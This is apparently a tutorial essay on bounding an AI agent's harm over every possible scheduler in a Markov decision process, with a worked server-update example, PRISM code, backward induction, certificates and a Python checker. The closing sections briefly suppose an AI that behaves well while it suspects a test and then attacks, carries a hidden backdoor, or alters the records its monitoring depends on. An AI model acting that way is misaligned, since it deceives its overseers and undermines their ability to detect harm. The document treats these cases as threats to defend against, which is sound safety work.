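# Bounding Harm over Every Possible AI Policy: Maximum Bounded Reachability in Markov Decision Processes

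## What does it mean to bound harm over every scheduler?

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a system whose behavior depends on both choice and chance. In each state, an agent picks one of the available actions, which determines how likely each next state is. Planning and robotics researchers use MDPs to look for good ways of acting, while researchers in formal verification, the field that proves facts about systems mathematically, often use them to find out how badly things could go. One quantity they compute is maximum bounded reachability, which is the highest probability, over every possible way of choosing actions, that the system enters a given set of states within a fixed number of steps. If those states are harmful and the agent is an AI, this is an upper limit on the probability that the AI causes harm in the model within that many steps, and researchers can compute it without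 knowing how the AI chooses its actions.

That helps because the AI is usually the part nobody can describe. An engineer can write down what a file server does when a program deletes a file, but it is much harder to write down what a language model will do on that server. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*, describe this difficulty in terms of control theory. Some of an agent's actions, such as deleting a database or wiring a payment, cannot be undone. The language model that picks the actions is opaque, and its owner replaces it within months, so a safety argument about one particular model soon goes out of date. In a file-system sandbox, they ran seven controllers with the same tools: a simple script and six configurations of small open-weights models. About a quarter of the episodes contained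 a planted malicious instruction. Without a safeguard, the share of episodes that ended in harm ranged from zero to 84.7%, depending on the controller.

Testing each new model helps, but it doesn't guarantee safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that red-teamers, who attack a system to find its faults, can miss a serious failure. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, and users got round its precautions within a day.

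If the engineers have a decent model of the setting but no verified description of the AI, they can leave the AI's choices open and compute the worst result that any way of choosing could produce.

### The model

In *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues define an MDP as a finite set of states, a starting state, a finite set of actions, a transition function and a labelling. The transition function δ takes a state and an action available there, and returns a probability distribution over next states. Every state has at least one available action, so the process never gets stuck. The labelling marks states with facts of interest, which can include "harm". Each step starts with a choice of action, to which the model assigns no probability, followed by a random draw of the next state from that action's distribution.

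Modeling an AI agent requires deciding what counts as a state. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), states usually record the agent's configuration (its progress on the task, the contents of its memory, and the tools it has called), and labels record safety-relevant facts, such as that the user has authenticated or that personal data is exposed. Baheri and Wei compress an agent's whole transcript into a few such yes-or-no facts.

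In a small example MDP, an agent has to install an update on a running server. The server starts in the state Normal, where the agent has three actions. It can leave the server alone (*idle*), with a small risk at each step that the unpatched server fails. It can install everything at once (*quick*), which either finishes the job or wrecks the server. Or it can prepare the installation piece by piece (*stage*), which half the time changes nothing and half the time opens a hole that nobody can close.

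| State | Action | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | idle | Harm with probability 0.01, Normal with 0.99 |
| Normal | quick | Harm with probability 0.4, Done with 0.6 |
| Normal | stage | Exposed with probability 0.5, Normal with 0.5 |
| Exposed | only one | Harm with certainty |
| Harm | only one | stays in Harm |
| Done | only one | stays in Done |

Harm and Done are absorbing states, which the process never leaves once it enters them. The probabilities are invented, and much larger than any real operator would tolerate, to keep the arithmetic short.

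A path is one possible run, an alternating sequence of states and actions in which every transition has positive probability. "Normal, idle, Normal, quick, Done" is a path. Its probability depends on how the agent chooses actions.

### Schedulers

A scheduler is any rule for making the open choices. Formally, it is a function σ that takes the path so far and returns a probability distribution over the actions available in the path's last state, so it can use the whole history and choose at random. The literature also calls this an adversary, a strategy or a policy, often within one paper. Below, "scheduler" means any such rule, and "AI policy" means the one the deployed AI follows. A language model that reads its full transcript and samples its next tool call is one of infinitely many schedulers for the MDP.

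Once a scheduler σ is fixed, no choices remain, and the MDP becomes an ordinary Markov chain, the *induced Markov chain*, whose states are the finite paths of the MDP. The probability of extending a path ρ by action a and next state s is σ(ρ)(a) · δ(last(ρ), a)(s), which is the chance that the scheduler picks a after ρ times the chance that a then leads to s.

One scheduler idles on the first step and, if the server is still in Normal, chooses *quick* on the second. Harm occurs on the first step with probability 0.01. With probability 0.99 it does not, and *quick* then causes harm with probability 0.4, which adds 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396. The total probability of harm within two steps is 0.406. This scheduler chooses different actions on different visits to the same state, and how much that freedom matters depends on the horizon.

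If we also put probabilities on the agent's choices, the resulting harm probability would depend mostly on our guess about how it behaves. Guessing that it takes each of the three actions a third of the time gives a first-step harm probability of about 0.137, but an agent that always takes *quick* has a first-step risk of 0.4, nearly three times as high. Parker (2011), in a set of Oxford lecture slides titled *Probabilistic Model Checking*, says that some aspects of a system are not probabilistic and that we should not model them as if they were. His examples include an unknown attacker on a security protocol. An AI that nobody has examined seems to me to belong in the same category, whether or not it intends harm.

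### The highest and lowest probability of harm

Bounded reachability puts a limit on time. For a horizon k, the event "harm within k steps" contains every path that has a harm state at one of the positions 0 to k, and a step is one transition. Each scheduler σ gives this event a probability, Pr^σ(harm within k). The two numbers of interest are the extremes over all schedulers:

Pmax(k) = sup over σ of Pr^σ(harm within k)

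Pmin(k) = inf over σ of Pr^σ(harm within k)

The supremum is the smallest number that no scheduler's probability exceeds, and the infimum is the largest number that none falls below. The definitions use these instead of a maximum and minimum because there are infinitely many schedulers, and an infinite set of values need not have a largest or smallest member. Parker gives an example with no time limit in which schedulers that delay a coin toss longer and longer reach the target with probability 0.5, 0.65, 0.755 and so on. None of these schedulers attains the supremum of 1, but the one that delays the toss forever does. Forejt and colleagues note that in a finite MDP with no time limit, some scheduler always attains the highest probability of reaching a target and some scheduler the lowest. Baheri and Wei prove that, in their agent model, some scheduler also attains the supremum over a finite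 horizon.

A safety claim can also use any number u with Pmax(k) ≤ u instead of the exact value of Pmax(k). *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines an upper bound this way for the related problem of weighted targets.

For the server with k = 1, the calculation fits on one line. Only the first choice counts, so a scheduler comes down to three probabilities that sum to one: x for *idle*, y for *quick* and z for *stage*. Its chance of causing harm within one step is

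0.01·x + 0.4·y + 0·z.

This is a weighted average of 0.01, 0.4 and 0, so it cannot leave the range from 0 to 0.4, and tossing coins cannot push it past the worst single action. Always taking *quick* gives 0.4 and always taking *stage* gives 0. Hence Pmax(1) = 0.4 and Pmin(1) = 0. (From Exposed both numbers would be 1, and from Done both would be 0.)

A harm probability means almost nothing without its horizon. *Stage* has a harm probability of zero, and so comes out as the safest action, only because the count stops after one step. Half the time it leads to Exposed, where harm follows on the next step, so an agent that starts with *stage* has at least a 50% chance of causing harm within two steps.

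If Pmin(k) is higher than the operator can tolerate, no AI policy will meet the target in this setting, so the operator has to change the setting.

### Why "at most p" means "for all schedulers"

Verification tools require properties to be written in a formal language. A common one for MDPs is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). In PCTL, the requirement "harm within k steps has probability at most p" is written P≤p [F≤k harm]. The F stands for "future", and F≤k harm means that harm holds at some point within the next k steps.

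In a Markov chain, this formula compares one probability with p. In an MDP, that probability can depend on the scheduler. By the convention Forejt and colleagues set out, the formula is true in a state exactly when the inequality holds for every scheduler in the class under consideration, normally all schedulers.

Every scheduler's harm probability is at most p exactly when the supremum of these probabilities, Pmax(k), is at most p. If p is an upper bound on all of them, the supremum is at most p because it is the least upper bound. Conversely, if the supremum is at most p, so is every individual probability. The checker can therefore compute Pmax(k) and compare it with p once. For "strictly less than p", the argument also needs some scheduler to attain the supremum, since otherwise every scheduler could stay below p while the supremum equalled p. By the same argument with the infimum, "at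 least p" holds for every scheduler exactly when Pmin(k) is at least p.

PRISM, a widely used probabilistic model checker, accepts these questions almost verbatim. The server looks like this in its modelling language:

```
mdp

module server
  // 0 = Normal, 1 = Exposed, 2 = Harm, 3 = Done
  s : [0..3] init 0;

  [idle]  s=0 -> 0.01:(s'=2) + 0.99:(s'=0);
  [quick] s=0 -> 0.4:(s'=2) + 0.6:(s'=3);
  [stage] s=0 -> 0.5:(s'=1) + 0.5:(s'=0);
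  [fail]  s=1 -> (s'=2);
  [stay]  s>=2 -> (s'=s);
endmodule

label "harm" = s=2;
```

PRISM's manual page *The P operator* gives the query syntax and confirms the reading "for all possible policies/strategies". For k = 1, the queries are as follows.

| Query | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `Pmax=? [ F<=1 "harm" ]` | highest harm probability over all schedulers | 0.4 |
| `Pmin=? [ F<=1 "harm" ]` | lowest harm probability over all schedulers | 0 |
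| `P<=0.4 [ F<=1 "harm" ]` | every scheduler causes harm with probability at most 0.4 | true |
| `P<=0.3 [ F<=1 "harm" ]` | every scheduler causes harm with probability at most 0.3 | false |
| `P>0.3 [ F<=1 "harm" ]` | every scheduler causes harm with probability above 0.3 | false |

The last two rows are both false because the scheduler *quick* breaks the 0.3 limit and the scheduler *idle* stays well within it. For a Markov chain, they could not both be false. When `P<=0.3` fails, the engineer learns that at least one scheduler is too dangerous, but not yet whether the AI that will actually run is. PRISM can also produce a scheduler that attains the optimum, which shows where the danger comes from.

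An operator may prefer to write a safety requirement as "the server stays out of harm for k steps with probability at least 0.6". This requirement bounds Pmax(k), even though "at least" suggests Pmin(k), because it sets a minimum on the probability of staying safe. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) calls that probability the avoidance probability and notes that the policy that maximises it minimises reachability, and vice versa. The lowest probability of staying safe is therefore 1 − Pmax(k), and `P>=0.6 [ G<=1 !"harm" ]`, where `G` means "throughout" and `!` means "not", is the same requirement as `P<=0.4 [ F<=1 "harm" ]`.

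Sometimes the operator wants to know whether any acceptable scheduler exists. PCTL has no separate symbol for "some scheduler", but you can express it with negation. "Some scheduler keeps the harm probability at or below p" is the negation of "every scheduler exceeds p", so you check `P>p` and negate the result. For the server at k = 1, such a scheduler exists for any p because of *stage*.

Storm, a model checker with a Python interface, is an alternative to PRISM. In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) teach the same workflow for MDPs in Storm.

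### Its place in guaranteed-safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues coined the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable guarantee that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model. For the all-scheduler bound, the MDP is the world model, "harm within k steps has probability at most p" is the specification, and the model checker is the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues mention PCTL and constraints on reachability probabilities as possible specification languages.

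In their formal definition, the verifier takes a policy π and a world model m, and computes or estimates how well π does in m. The finished system is a tuple that contains π. ARIA, the British research agency that funds work in this area, likewise describes proof certificates as verifying that "a controller composed with a world model satisfies its specification". If the developer replaces the controller, somebody has to verify the new one. The all-scheduler bound drops π from the inputs and takes the supremum over every policy the model allows. One computation then covers the present AI and its successors for as long as the model stays accurate, but the bound may be far higher than the risk from any AI anyone would deploy.

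Human behaviour is too complicated to predict, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a world model could list possible behaviours for each person and that the verifier should check the specification against every one. Bounding harm over all schedulers treats the AI the same way. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) does this without probabilities. It models the AI as an oracle that may emit any action its interface permits, and proves that the surrounding software satisfies its policy whatever the oracle emits.

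## How is the maximum computed, and how can someone else check it?

An MDP has infinitely many schedulers, so nobody can find Pmax(k) by trying each one. Even the fixed plans, which list one of the server's three actions for each of 20 steps, number about 3.5 billion. Model checkers instead start at the end of the horizon, where one step remains and the worst action is easy to see, and work back to the beginning. Richard Bellman introduced this method, called backward induction or value iteration, in the 1950s.

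### Working back from the last step

Backward induction gives each state s a number V_n(s) for every number n of steps left. With no steps left, only a state that is already harmful counts:

V_0(s) = 1 if s is a harm state, and 0 otherwise.

With n ≥ 1 steps left, a harm state keeps the value 1, and any other state takes the value of its worst action:

V_n(s) = max over a of Σ_s′ δ(s, a)(s′) · V_{n−1}(s′).

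The sum is the average of the values one step later, weighted by how likely action a is to lead to each next state. After k rounds, V_k(start) is Pmax(k). Replacing max with min gives Pmin(k). Katoen (2018), in *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, writes the recursion for a slightly broader property, in which some condition must hold until the system reaches a target state. Non-target states that break the condition get the value 0. An engineer could use this to count only the harm that happens before anyone raises an alarm.

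On the server, Exposed has the value 1 as soon as one step is left, and Done always has the value 0. Only Normal takes any work. Its three actions are worth

- *idle*: 0.01 + 0.99 · V_{n−1}(Normal)
- *quick*: 0.4
- *stage*: 0.5 · V_{n−1}(Exposed) + 0.5 · V_{n−1}(Normal)

and the largest of the three is V_n(Normal).

| k | idle | quick | stage | Pmax(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
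| 2 | 0.406 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.703 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.8515 | 0.4 | 0.925 | 0.925 |

The entry 0.406 belongs to the scheduler that idles once and then takes *quick*. From k = 2 on, *stage* is the most harmful first action. On the last step *quick* is more harmful, because a newly opened hole needs one more step to do damage. The pattern continues as Pmax(k) = 1 − 0.6 · 0.5^(k−1), so the highest probability of harm approaches 1 as k grows.

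For the minimum, each round takes the smallest of the three values.

| k | idle | quick | stage | Pmin(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0199 | 0.4 | 0.505 | 0.0199 |

Pmin(k) keeps rising by a little under 0.01 per step until k = 52, where it levels off at 0.4. Leaving the server unpatched for that many steps is riskier than trying the quick installation once.

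Computing the maximum for horizon k also gives the maximum for every shorter horizon, so the operator gets the whole curve of maximum harm against time with no extra work.

### Why k rounds give the exact maximum

The claim to prove is that, for every n and state s, no scheduler starting in s has a probability above V_n(s) of causing harm within n steps, and some scheduler has a probability of exactly V_n(s).

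For n = 0 there is nothing to choose, and the claim is the definition of V_0. Suppose it holds for n − 1. In a harm state, V_n(s) and the probability are both 1. In any other state, take an arbitrary scheduler σ. It picks action a with probability σ(s)(a), and chance then picks the next state s′. From there σ has n − 1 steps left. What it does in them may depend on everything that has happened so far, but it is still a scheduler, so by assumption it causes harm with probability at most V_{n−1}(s′). The total probability of harm is therefore at most

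Σ_a σ(s)(a) · [ Σ_s′ δ(s, a)(s′) · V_{n−1}(s′) ].

V_n(s) is the largest of the brackets. The weights σ(s)(a) sum to one, so the weighted sum of the brackets is an average of them and is therefore at most V_n(s).

To prove the other half of the claim, we construct a scheduler that first takes an action that maximizes the bracketed expression. After the transition to s′, it follows a scheduler that achieves V_{n−1}(s′). With this scheduler, every "at most" above becomes an equality, which completes the induction.

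The proof covers schedulers that toss coins and schedulers that remember everything, although the recursion mentions neither.

### What the computation costs

Each round visits every transition of the MDP once, so k rounds take about k multiplications per transition. The server has nine transitions, so a horizon of 1,000 steps takes 9,000 multiplications. The board game that Volk and colleagues use to teach Storm has 22,469 states and 44,954 transitions, so the same horizon would take about 45 million multiplications, or roughly a second on an ordinary laptop. The calculation needs to keep only two lists of values in memory, one for the current round and one for the previous round.

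A harm budget for an AI agent could limit tool calls or money spent without counting internal steps. The traditional method copies the state space once for each possible value of the counter, which can exhaust memory. *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* (Hahn and Hartmanns, 2016) gives three algorithms that avoid these copies, and each produces the results for all budgets from 0 up to the chosen limit in one run. Storm also accepts such queries. In the board game, each round takes two transitions, throwing the die and acting on it, and Volk and colleagues ask for the highest chance of winning within each number of rounds from 0 to 40.

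Very long horizons are harder in theory. A horizon of one million takes only 20 binary digits to write down, but backward induction needs a million rounds, so its running time is exponential in the length of the input. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) proves that deciding whether a given action is an optimal first move in an MDP is EXPTIME-complete when the horizon is written in binary, even if the only goal is to reach a target state within the horizon. This means the problem is among the hardest that can be solved in exponential time, and no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it in general. If the horizon is at most polynomial in the size of the MDP, the problem can be solved in polynomial time, as Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987.

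The length of the numbers is part of the difficulty. In the server example, Pmax takes the values 0.7, 0.85, 0.925, 0.9625 and 0.98125, gaining one digit each round, so at a horizon of a million the exact answer has about a million digits.

A safety claim requires showing that the maximum probability stays below a threshold, but the result of Balaji and colleagues is about choosing the best first action. They left open the complexity of the threshold question for expected rewards. In the extreme case, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether some scheduler is certain to reach the target within the horizon.

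None of this should be a problem when bounding an agent's harm over a few thousand steps. The number of states is a much more likely obstacle. If the state records 30 yes-or-no facts about the agent and its surroundings, the MDP can have about a billion states, and the computation has to visit every reachable one in each round.

### Rounding, and why there is no stopping problem

Model checkers usually calculate with floating-point numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits, so every round adds a small rounding error. Later rounds don't amplify these errors, because if every value going into a round is off by at most e, then each weighted average is off by at most e, and so is the largest of them. If each round adds a new error of at most η, the total error after k rounds is at most k · η. For actions with a few possible outcomes, η is below 10^−15, so the total error after a million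 rounds is less than one in a billion.

Rounding error matters only if the result lies very close to the threshold. In that case, the engineer can set the processor to round every operation up. Backward induction only multiplies, adds and compares non-negative numbers, so rounding up can never lower the result. The computed value is therefore an upper bound on the exact maximum.

A worse problem arises without a time limit, because the rounds never end and the program needs a rule for when to stop. Hahn and Hartmanns give a common one, which stops the program once no value has changed by more than a small fraction ε of itself. But values can change slowly while they are still far from the answer. On a server where the agent can only idle, for example, harm is certain in the long run, but its probability after n steps is 1 − 0.99^n, which rises slowly. With ε = 0.01, the program stops after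 70 rounds and returns about 0.505, when the right answer is 1. The error also understates the risk, which is the wrong direction for a safety claim. Volk and colleagues show a milder case in Storm, where loosening the precision from one in a million to 0.1 lowers the computed chance of winning the board game from 0.6314 to 0.5815.

Interval iteration fixes this problem by running a second sequence of values down from 1 and stopping when the two sequences are close enough. It needs extra preparation, because the upper sequence can get stuck above the true value where a scheduler can cycle among the same states forever. Bounded reachability needs neither the second sequence nor the preparation, because the horizon fixes the number of rounds in advance and the answer after the last round is exact up to rounding.

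### A certificate made of vectors

Someone who receives the claim "Pmax(k) is at most p" may not want to trust the software that produced it. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) list the ways a model checker can go wrong: ordinary bugs, algorithms that nobody has noticed are unsound, floating-point errors, and faults in outside libraries. They propose a certificate that lets a much simpler program check the result.

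For bounded reachability, a certificate can consist of k + 1 vectors x_0, x_1, …, x_k, each of which gives a number to every state. They have to meet three conditions:

1. Every x_i is 1 on harm states and at least 0 elsewhere.
2. For every i from 1 to k, every state s outside harm and every action a available in s, x_i(s) ≥ Σ_s′ δ(s, a)(s′) · x_{i−1}(s′).
3. x_k(start) ≤ p.

The second condition uses a Bellman inequality, which requires a state's value with i steps left to be at least the average value one step later, whichever action the agent takes.

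Any vectors that pass prove the claim. By the first condition, x_0 is at least V_0 everywhere. Suppose x_{i−1} is at least V_{i−1} everywhere. Then for each action a in a state s outside harm,

x_i(s) ≥ Σ_s′ δ(s, a)(s′) · x_{i−1}(s′) ≥ Σ_s′ δ(s, a)(s′) · V_{i−1}(s′).

This also holds for the worst action, for which the right-hand side is V_i(s). So x_i is at least V_i in every state, and after k steps Pmax(k) = V_k(start) ≤ x_k(start) ≤ p. The argument is valid whether the vectors came from a buggy program, a linear-programming solver or a language model.

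The checker for the server fits in a few lines of Python.

```python
from fractions import Fraction as F

mdp = {
  "Normal":  {"idle":  {"Harm": F(1, 100), "Normal": F(99, 100)},
              "quick": {"Harm": F(2, 5), "Done": F(3, 5)},
              "stage": {"Exposed": F(1, 2), "Normal": F(1, 2)}},
  "Exposed": {"fail": {"Harm": F(1)}},
  "Harm":    {"stay": {"Harm": F(1)}},
  "Done":    {"stay": {"Done": F(1)}},
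}

def check(x, k, p, start="Normal"):
    if len(x) != k + 1:
        return False
    for i in range(k + 1):
        for s in mdp:
            if s == "Harm":
                if x[i][s] != 1:
                    return False
                continue
            if x[i][s] < 0:
                return False
            if i > 0:
                for outcome in mdp[s].values():
                    if x[i][s] < sum(q * x[i-1][t] for t, q in outcome.items()):
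                        return False
    return x[k][start] <= p
```

The checker uses exact fractions, so rounding errors cannot make it accept a false inequality. It also needs the right MDP. If *quick* fails with probability 0.4 but the model uses 0.04, even a valid certificate for that model would be worthless. The two parties therefore have to agree on the model first, and the checker should build it from the agreed description.

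The vectors sent can be V_0 to V_k themselves. Checking them takes about as much arithmetic as computing them did, so the main benefit is having to trust only a short checking program instead of a large one. The vectors may also be larger than necessary, so they can be rounded up to keep the numbers short, which makes exact checking practical. Rounded up to two decimals at every step, the values for Normal are 0.4, 0.7, 0.85, 0.93 and 0.97. They satisfy every inequality, and the last is an upper bound on the exact Pmax(5) of 0.9625. Longer horizons need more decimals, because with two the rounded value reaches 1 by the seventh step. Vectors computed in floating-point arithmetic can also be corrected by increasing them. If each step was off by at most η, adding i · η to x_i outside the harm states restores all the inequalities and raises the bound by k · η.

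Slightly different conditions certify a lower bound. The vector x_0 must be 0 outside harm, and in each state the reversed inequality must hold for at least one action. The same induction then shows that Pmax(k) is at least x_k(start). If an engineer publishes both certificates, readers can see how close the upper bound is to Pmax(k).

### Certificates in existing tools

Chatterjee and colleagues certify a bound on the probability of harm with no time limit, using one vector x instead of k + 1 vectors. The vector must satisfy x(s) ≥ Σ_s′ δ(s, a)(s′) · x(s′) for every action. It then bounds the probability of ever reaching harm, and therefore of reaching it within any k steps. In the server example, Exposed must have the value 1, so *stage* requires x(Normal) ≥ 0.5 + 0.5 · x(Normal), which means x(Normal) must be at least 1. That bound is correct, because an agent that keeps staging eventually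 causes harm with probability 1, but it doesn't help an operator who asked about k steps.

Lower bounds are harder to prove without a horizon, because the vector that is 1 everywhere satisfies the reversed inequality in every MDP, even one in which harm is unreachable. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a ranking function, which bounds the distance to the target and so proves that progress toward it is possible. With a horizon, the index i already serves this purpose.

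They proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that their certificates are sound, generated a verified checker from the proof, and changed Storm to produce the certificates. Policy iteration with exact fractions gave only valid certificates. Ordinary floating-point interval iteration gave many invalid ones, because small rounding errors were enough to break an inequality. Directed rounding helped, as did smoothing, which mixes each new vector with the previous one. Between them, exact policy iteration and the best floating-point variant solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark instances. With the exact method, producing a certificate typically took up to twice as long as model checking without one. With floating point, it took one and a half to four times as long. The verified checker took a few seconds for models of about 100,000 states and usually under 30 seconds for a million.

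This checker can also handle a time limit if the engineer includes the number of steps left in each state. Each state s becomes a pair (s, i), where i is the number of steps left. Each action lowers i by one, and the process stops at i = 0. Reaching harm at any time in the enlarged model is then the same event as reaching it within k steps in the original, and the single vector on pairs contains the same values as the sequence x_0 to x_k. The enlarged model has k + 1 copies of every original state. With 1,000 states and a horizon of 1,000, that is about a million pairs, close to what the verified checker handled in half a minute.

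The remaining gap in this chain is Storm's translation of the PRISM description into an explicit list of states and transitions, which Chatterjee and colleagues have not verified. A bug there would yield a valid certificate for the wrong MDP. The alternative to checking each result is to verify the model checker itself. *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (2026), which formalises another probabilistic algorithm in Isabelle, cites an example of this by Kohlen and colleagues, a formally verified floating-point version of interval iteration.

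Other researchers search for proofs by constructing such vectors. In *Exploiting Adjoints in Property Directed Reachability Analysis*, Kori, Ascari and colleagues (2023) construct a "positive chain", a sequence in which each vector lies above the matching round of backward induction. The chain is the sequence x_0, x_1, … with the index shifted by one. Their algorithm lengthens and tightens the chain, and if some vector is nowhere larger than the one before it, the bound holds for all time. *PrIC3* (2020) describes a search for a single vector that stays under the threshold at the start state and that another round of backward induction would not raise. If the threshold is too low, the algorithm instead looks for a part of the MDP that is enough to exceed it, which the engineer can then try to fix.

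*Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) extends certificates to cover several requirements at once, including requirements on behaviour that never ends, such as a rule that backups must keep happening forever.

### One function for the whole horizon

A certificate with k + 1 vectors grows with the horizon. A much smaller one consists of a single function B on the states and a single number c ≥ 0. B has to be at least 0 everywhere and at least 1 on harm states, and no action may raise it by more than c on average:

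Σ_s′ δ(s, a)(s′) · B(s′) ≤ B(s) + c, for every state s outside harm and every action a.

Then Pmax(k) ≤ B(start) + c · k.

B assigns each state a danger level. The process starts at level B(start), and any harmful state has a level of at least 1. Whatever the agent does, the expected level rises by at most c per step. If c is 0, B is a supermartingale, meaning its expected next value never exceeds its current value. Control theorists call functions of this kind barrier certificates.

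To prove the bound, turn B into vectors. Set x_i(s) = B(s) + c · i outside harm and x_i(s) = 1 on harm. Since B is at least 1 on harm, x_{i−1}(s′) is at most B(s′) + c · (i − 1) in every state s′. For every action, the average of x_{i−1} after one step is therefore at most

B(s) + c + c · (i − 1) = B(s) + c · i = x_i(s),

which is the Bellman inequality. The vectors x_0 to x_k form a valid certificate, and its value at the start is B(start) + c · k.

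For the server, take B(Normal) = 0.1, B(Exposed) = 0.7, B(Done) = 0, B(Harm) = 1 and c = 0.3.

| State and action | Average B after the step | B now + c |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, idle | 0.109 | 0.4 |
| Normal, quick | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Normal, stage | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Exposed | 1 | 1 |
| Done | 0 | 0.3 |

Every row passes, and the bound is 0.1 + 0.3 · k. It equals Pmax(k) at k = 1 (0.4) and k = 2 (0.7). At k = 3 the bound is 1, which is higher than Pmax(3) = 0.85.

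No other choice of B and c gives a better bound at k = 3. From Exposed, harm follows with certainty, so B(Exposed) ≥ 1 − c. The condition for *stage* is 0.5 · B(Exposed) + 0.5 · B(Normal) ≤ B(Normal) + c, which rearranges to B(Normal) ≥ B(Exposed) − 2c, so B(Normal) ≥ 1 − 3c. The bound B(Normal) + 3c is then at least 1, which gives no information about a probability. Longer horizons are no better, because the bound grows linearly with k while the maximum probability of harm levels off, and on this server it levels off too early for the bound to be useful.

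When the risk per step is small and roughly constant, the straight-line bound can be close to the true maximum. If the server had no *stage* action, the worst scheduler would idle until the last step and then take *quick*, which gives Pmax(10) ≈ 0.452. With B(Normal) = 13/33 and c = 1/165, the bound is about 0.455. At 100 steps, however, the bound is 1 again, while the true maximum is about 0.778.

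A linear program can find the best B and c, since every condition is linear in the unknowns. It has one unknown per state plus one for c, however long the horizon k is, because k appears only as a coefficient in the quantity to minimise. The checker tests one inequality per state and action and then does a single multiplication, so this work does not depend on k either. B can also be a formula, for instance in the number of files an agent has open, so it can be used even when there are too many states to list.

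If the curve flattens, a bound that multiplies the chance of safety by a constant factor at each step follows it more closely than a straight line does. Such a bound uses a factor g between 0 and 1 and a function S with values between 0 and 1 that is 0 on harm. From every state s outside harm, and under every action, the average of S after one step must be at least g · S(s). The vectors x_i(s) = 1 − g^i · S(s) then satisfy the Bellman inequalities, so Pmax(k) ≤ 1 − g^k · S(start). For the server, S can be 1 on Normal and Done and 0 on Exposed and Harm, with g = 0.5.

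| k | Pmax(k) | 0.1 + 0.3 · k | 1 − 0.5^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.925 | 1.3 | 0.9375 |

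## Why does the bound hold for an AI policy that nobody has examined?

Backward induction computes the highest probability of harm under any scheduler. So to bound the harm from an unexamined AI, we only need to show that the AI amounts to a scheduler, whatever goes on inside it. Most of the difficulty lies in the premises of this argument.

### The theorem

Suppose that an AI acts in an MDP for k steps, and that two conditions hold:

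1. At every step, it takes one of the actions available in the current state.
2. Whatever has happened so far and whatever the AI knows, the next state follows the distribution δ(s, a), where s is the current state and a is the action taken.

Then the probability of harm within k steps is at most Pmax(k).

To prove this, let σ(ρ)(a) be the probability that the AI takes action a after ρ, for each path ρ that can occur. For each ρ these probabilities sum to one, so σ is a scheduler, even if nobody can write it down. By the second condition, the probability of extending ρ by a and s′ is σ(ρ)(a) · δ(last(ρ), a)(s′), which is the formula for the Markov chain induced by σ. Every path therefore has the same probability under the AI as under σ, and so does harm. No scheduler's probability of harm exceeds Pmax(k), so the AI's doesn't either.

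The proof does not use the AI's weights, training or goals. An AI that behaves well for 50 steps because it suspects a test, and then attacks, is a history-dependent scheduler. If it also keeps private notes or tosses coins, the scheduler σ averages over them. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that somebody could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without the trigger. The bound covers a model with such a backdoor even if nobody finds it.

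Dalrymple and colleagues define a policy as a function π: (O × A)* × O → Δ(A), which takes the past observations and actions, together with the newest observation, and returns a probability distribution over actions. A scheduler is the same kind of function, except that it takes states instead of observations. If each state determines what the AI observes, a policy can be turned into a scheduler by replacing every state in the path with its observation and then applying π. (If observations are partly random, the engineer can make the latest one part of the state.) So every policy in their sense is a scheduler. Some schedulers are not policies, because they react to facts that the AI cannot see. Including them can make the bound higher than necessary but never too low.

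### How the premises can fail

The theorem is about a mathematical model, so its bound applies to an operator's real server only if several conditions hold.

The model has to contain every action that the AI can take. If the agent on the server can also wipe the disk, and wiping it is certain to cause harm, the real maximum for one step is 1, while the model gives 0.4. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that a misconfiguration had left cybersecurity test environments connected to the open internet, although the prompts stated that the models had no internet access. Adding a catch-all action that is assumed to cause harm would cover such gaps, but it would make Pmax(1) equal to 1 and the bound useless. It is better to use software that blocks every action not on the model's list. If that software fails with probability at most q during the k steps, whatever the AI tries, the real probability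 of harm is at most Pmax(k) + q.

The harm label has to cover every harm that the bound is meant to limit. In the server model, Done means that the installation finished. If the update also sends customers' passwords to a stranger, the run still ends in Done and counts as safe. Labels that depend on a record are worse, because an AI may be able to alter the record. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare a theory about when harm occurs with a theory about when somebody records it. As long as the recording works, both theories fit the data equally well, so more data can't separate them. Once the recording fails, the wrong theory fits better. They suggest treating tampering as itself a harm. In an MDP, the engineer can do this by giving the harm label to every state in which the monitor is off or the log is false.

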